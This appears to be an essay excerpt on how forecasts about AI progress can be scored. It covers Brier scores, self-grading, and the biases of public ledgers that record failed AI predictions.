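Bets work poorly for the largest questions about AI. Nobody could collect on a correct bet that AI will kill everyone, and if AI makes everyone extremely rich, the people who bet on that outcome will no longer need their winnings.

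### Probabilities and self-grading

A forecaster who gives a probability can be scored without finding an opponent. The AI Prophecy Index (2025), a website that grades AI forecasts, lists two that Ajeya Cotra of METR made with about 80% confidence for the end of 2026. She predicted that AI will solve the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad and that it will play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old. She will get a Brier score of 0.04 for each forecast that comes true and 0.64 for each that doesn't. The site also shows that in March 2026 she raised her forecast for the length of software tasks AI could complete from 24 hours to more than 100, so readers can judge both versions.

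American intelligence agencies have paid for large forecasting tournaments of this kind since 2011. Tetlock, who took part, told Knowledge at Wharton that interest in scoring forecasts was growing, but that the effect on the agencies was still "to be determined".

A probability is useless if nobody knows what event it refers to. Sempere reports that a fellow forecaster, Misha Yagudin, knew of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI". Agreeing on one takes a lot of work, and AI may make the agreed test irrelevant before the forecast's date arrives.

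Publishing a self-assessment takes little effort and lets readers see how forecasters explain their mistakes. In his study of futurists, Luu found that the more accurate ones tended to have learned from past errors, while the poor ones rarely examined theirs seriously. But people grade themselves generously. Kurzweil gave himself 86%, twice the mark he got from the most generous outside graders, and the experts Tetlock studied misremembered their own probabilities. Self-grading is useful only when forecasters keep their original words, dates and probabilities public so that others can check them, as Brooks and the AI Futures Project have done.

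### Do the public ledgers grade fairly?

Gardner and Tetlock imagined "running tallies of forecasters' accuracy rates" in 2011. Several websites now keep something similar for AI, including The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) and Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, a list compiled by machine.

| Ledger | What it covers | A questionable entry |
|---|---|---|
| The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions | 37 forecasts, all failed or still open | Gives Andrew Ng's 2016 phrase "the near future" a deadline of 2021 |
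| Keenable | 23 people in one version, of whom only Dreyfus was too pessimistic | Turns Dreyfus's criticism of 1960s chess programs into a claim that computers could never play well |
| AI Forecast Ledger | 11 of the "loudest" forecasts | Marks Hinton on the number of radiologists, though he said AI would "do better" than they did |
| AI Prophecy Index | 56 forecasts by three people | Confirms a forecast of $100 billion in AI revenue by counting all the cloud revenue of Amazon, Microsoft and Google |

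Records of failed forecasts can include disputed quotations without marking them as disputed. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions' *Marvin Minsky* lists the 1970 statement that a machine would match an average human being "in from three to eight years" as a failed forecast, citing the *Life* interview but not mentioning that Minsky denied saying it. Keenable also repeats the statement. A fair record would mark the quotation as disputed, explain why, and leave it out of any total.

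Undisputed quotations also lose qualifications. The Archive's entry on Minsky's 1967 sentence drops "I am convinced" and "few compartments of intellect", and its Hinton quotation stops before he allows that it could take ten years. The Archive also counts goals as forecasts. It includes a 2015 statement by Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project, that his team was "committed" to making sure his son would not need a driving licence at 16.

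Mistakes spread because the ledgers' compilers copy from one another. One version of Keenable's list, for example, cites the Archive for Hinton's forecast. A reader who finds the same claim on both sites may take it for confirmation, though the second site's compilers did not check it independently.

Selecting only failed forecasts misleads readers even when every entry is accurate. The Archive's stated purpose is "neither ridicule nor vindication", but it has no category for forecasts that came true. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita points out in Cato Unbound's *Fox-Hedging or Knowing* (2011) that anyone can find examples of failure, and that a proper assessment has to compare rates of success and failure across methods. A ledger could allow that comparison if its compilers chose the forecasters in advance, recorded every dated prediction those forecasters made, and set a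 simple extrapolation of past trends beside each one.

AI Forecast Ledger already keeps archived copies of its sources, publishes its grading rules and logs its changes. The log shows, for example, that it withdrew a verdict on Hinton for a week and then restored it with better evidence. A reader who thinks it has graded the wrong claim can check the sources and rules behind the verdict.

Better records of predictions would help only if people acted on them. When Hanson tried to sell companies a way for their own staff to forecast sales and completion dates, managers usually accepted that the forecasts would be cheap and more accurate than their existing ones, but most still did not want it.
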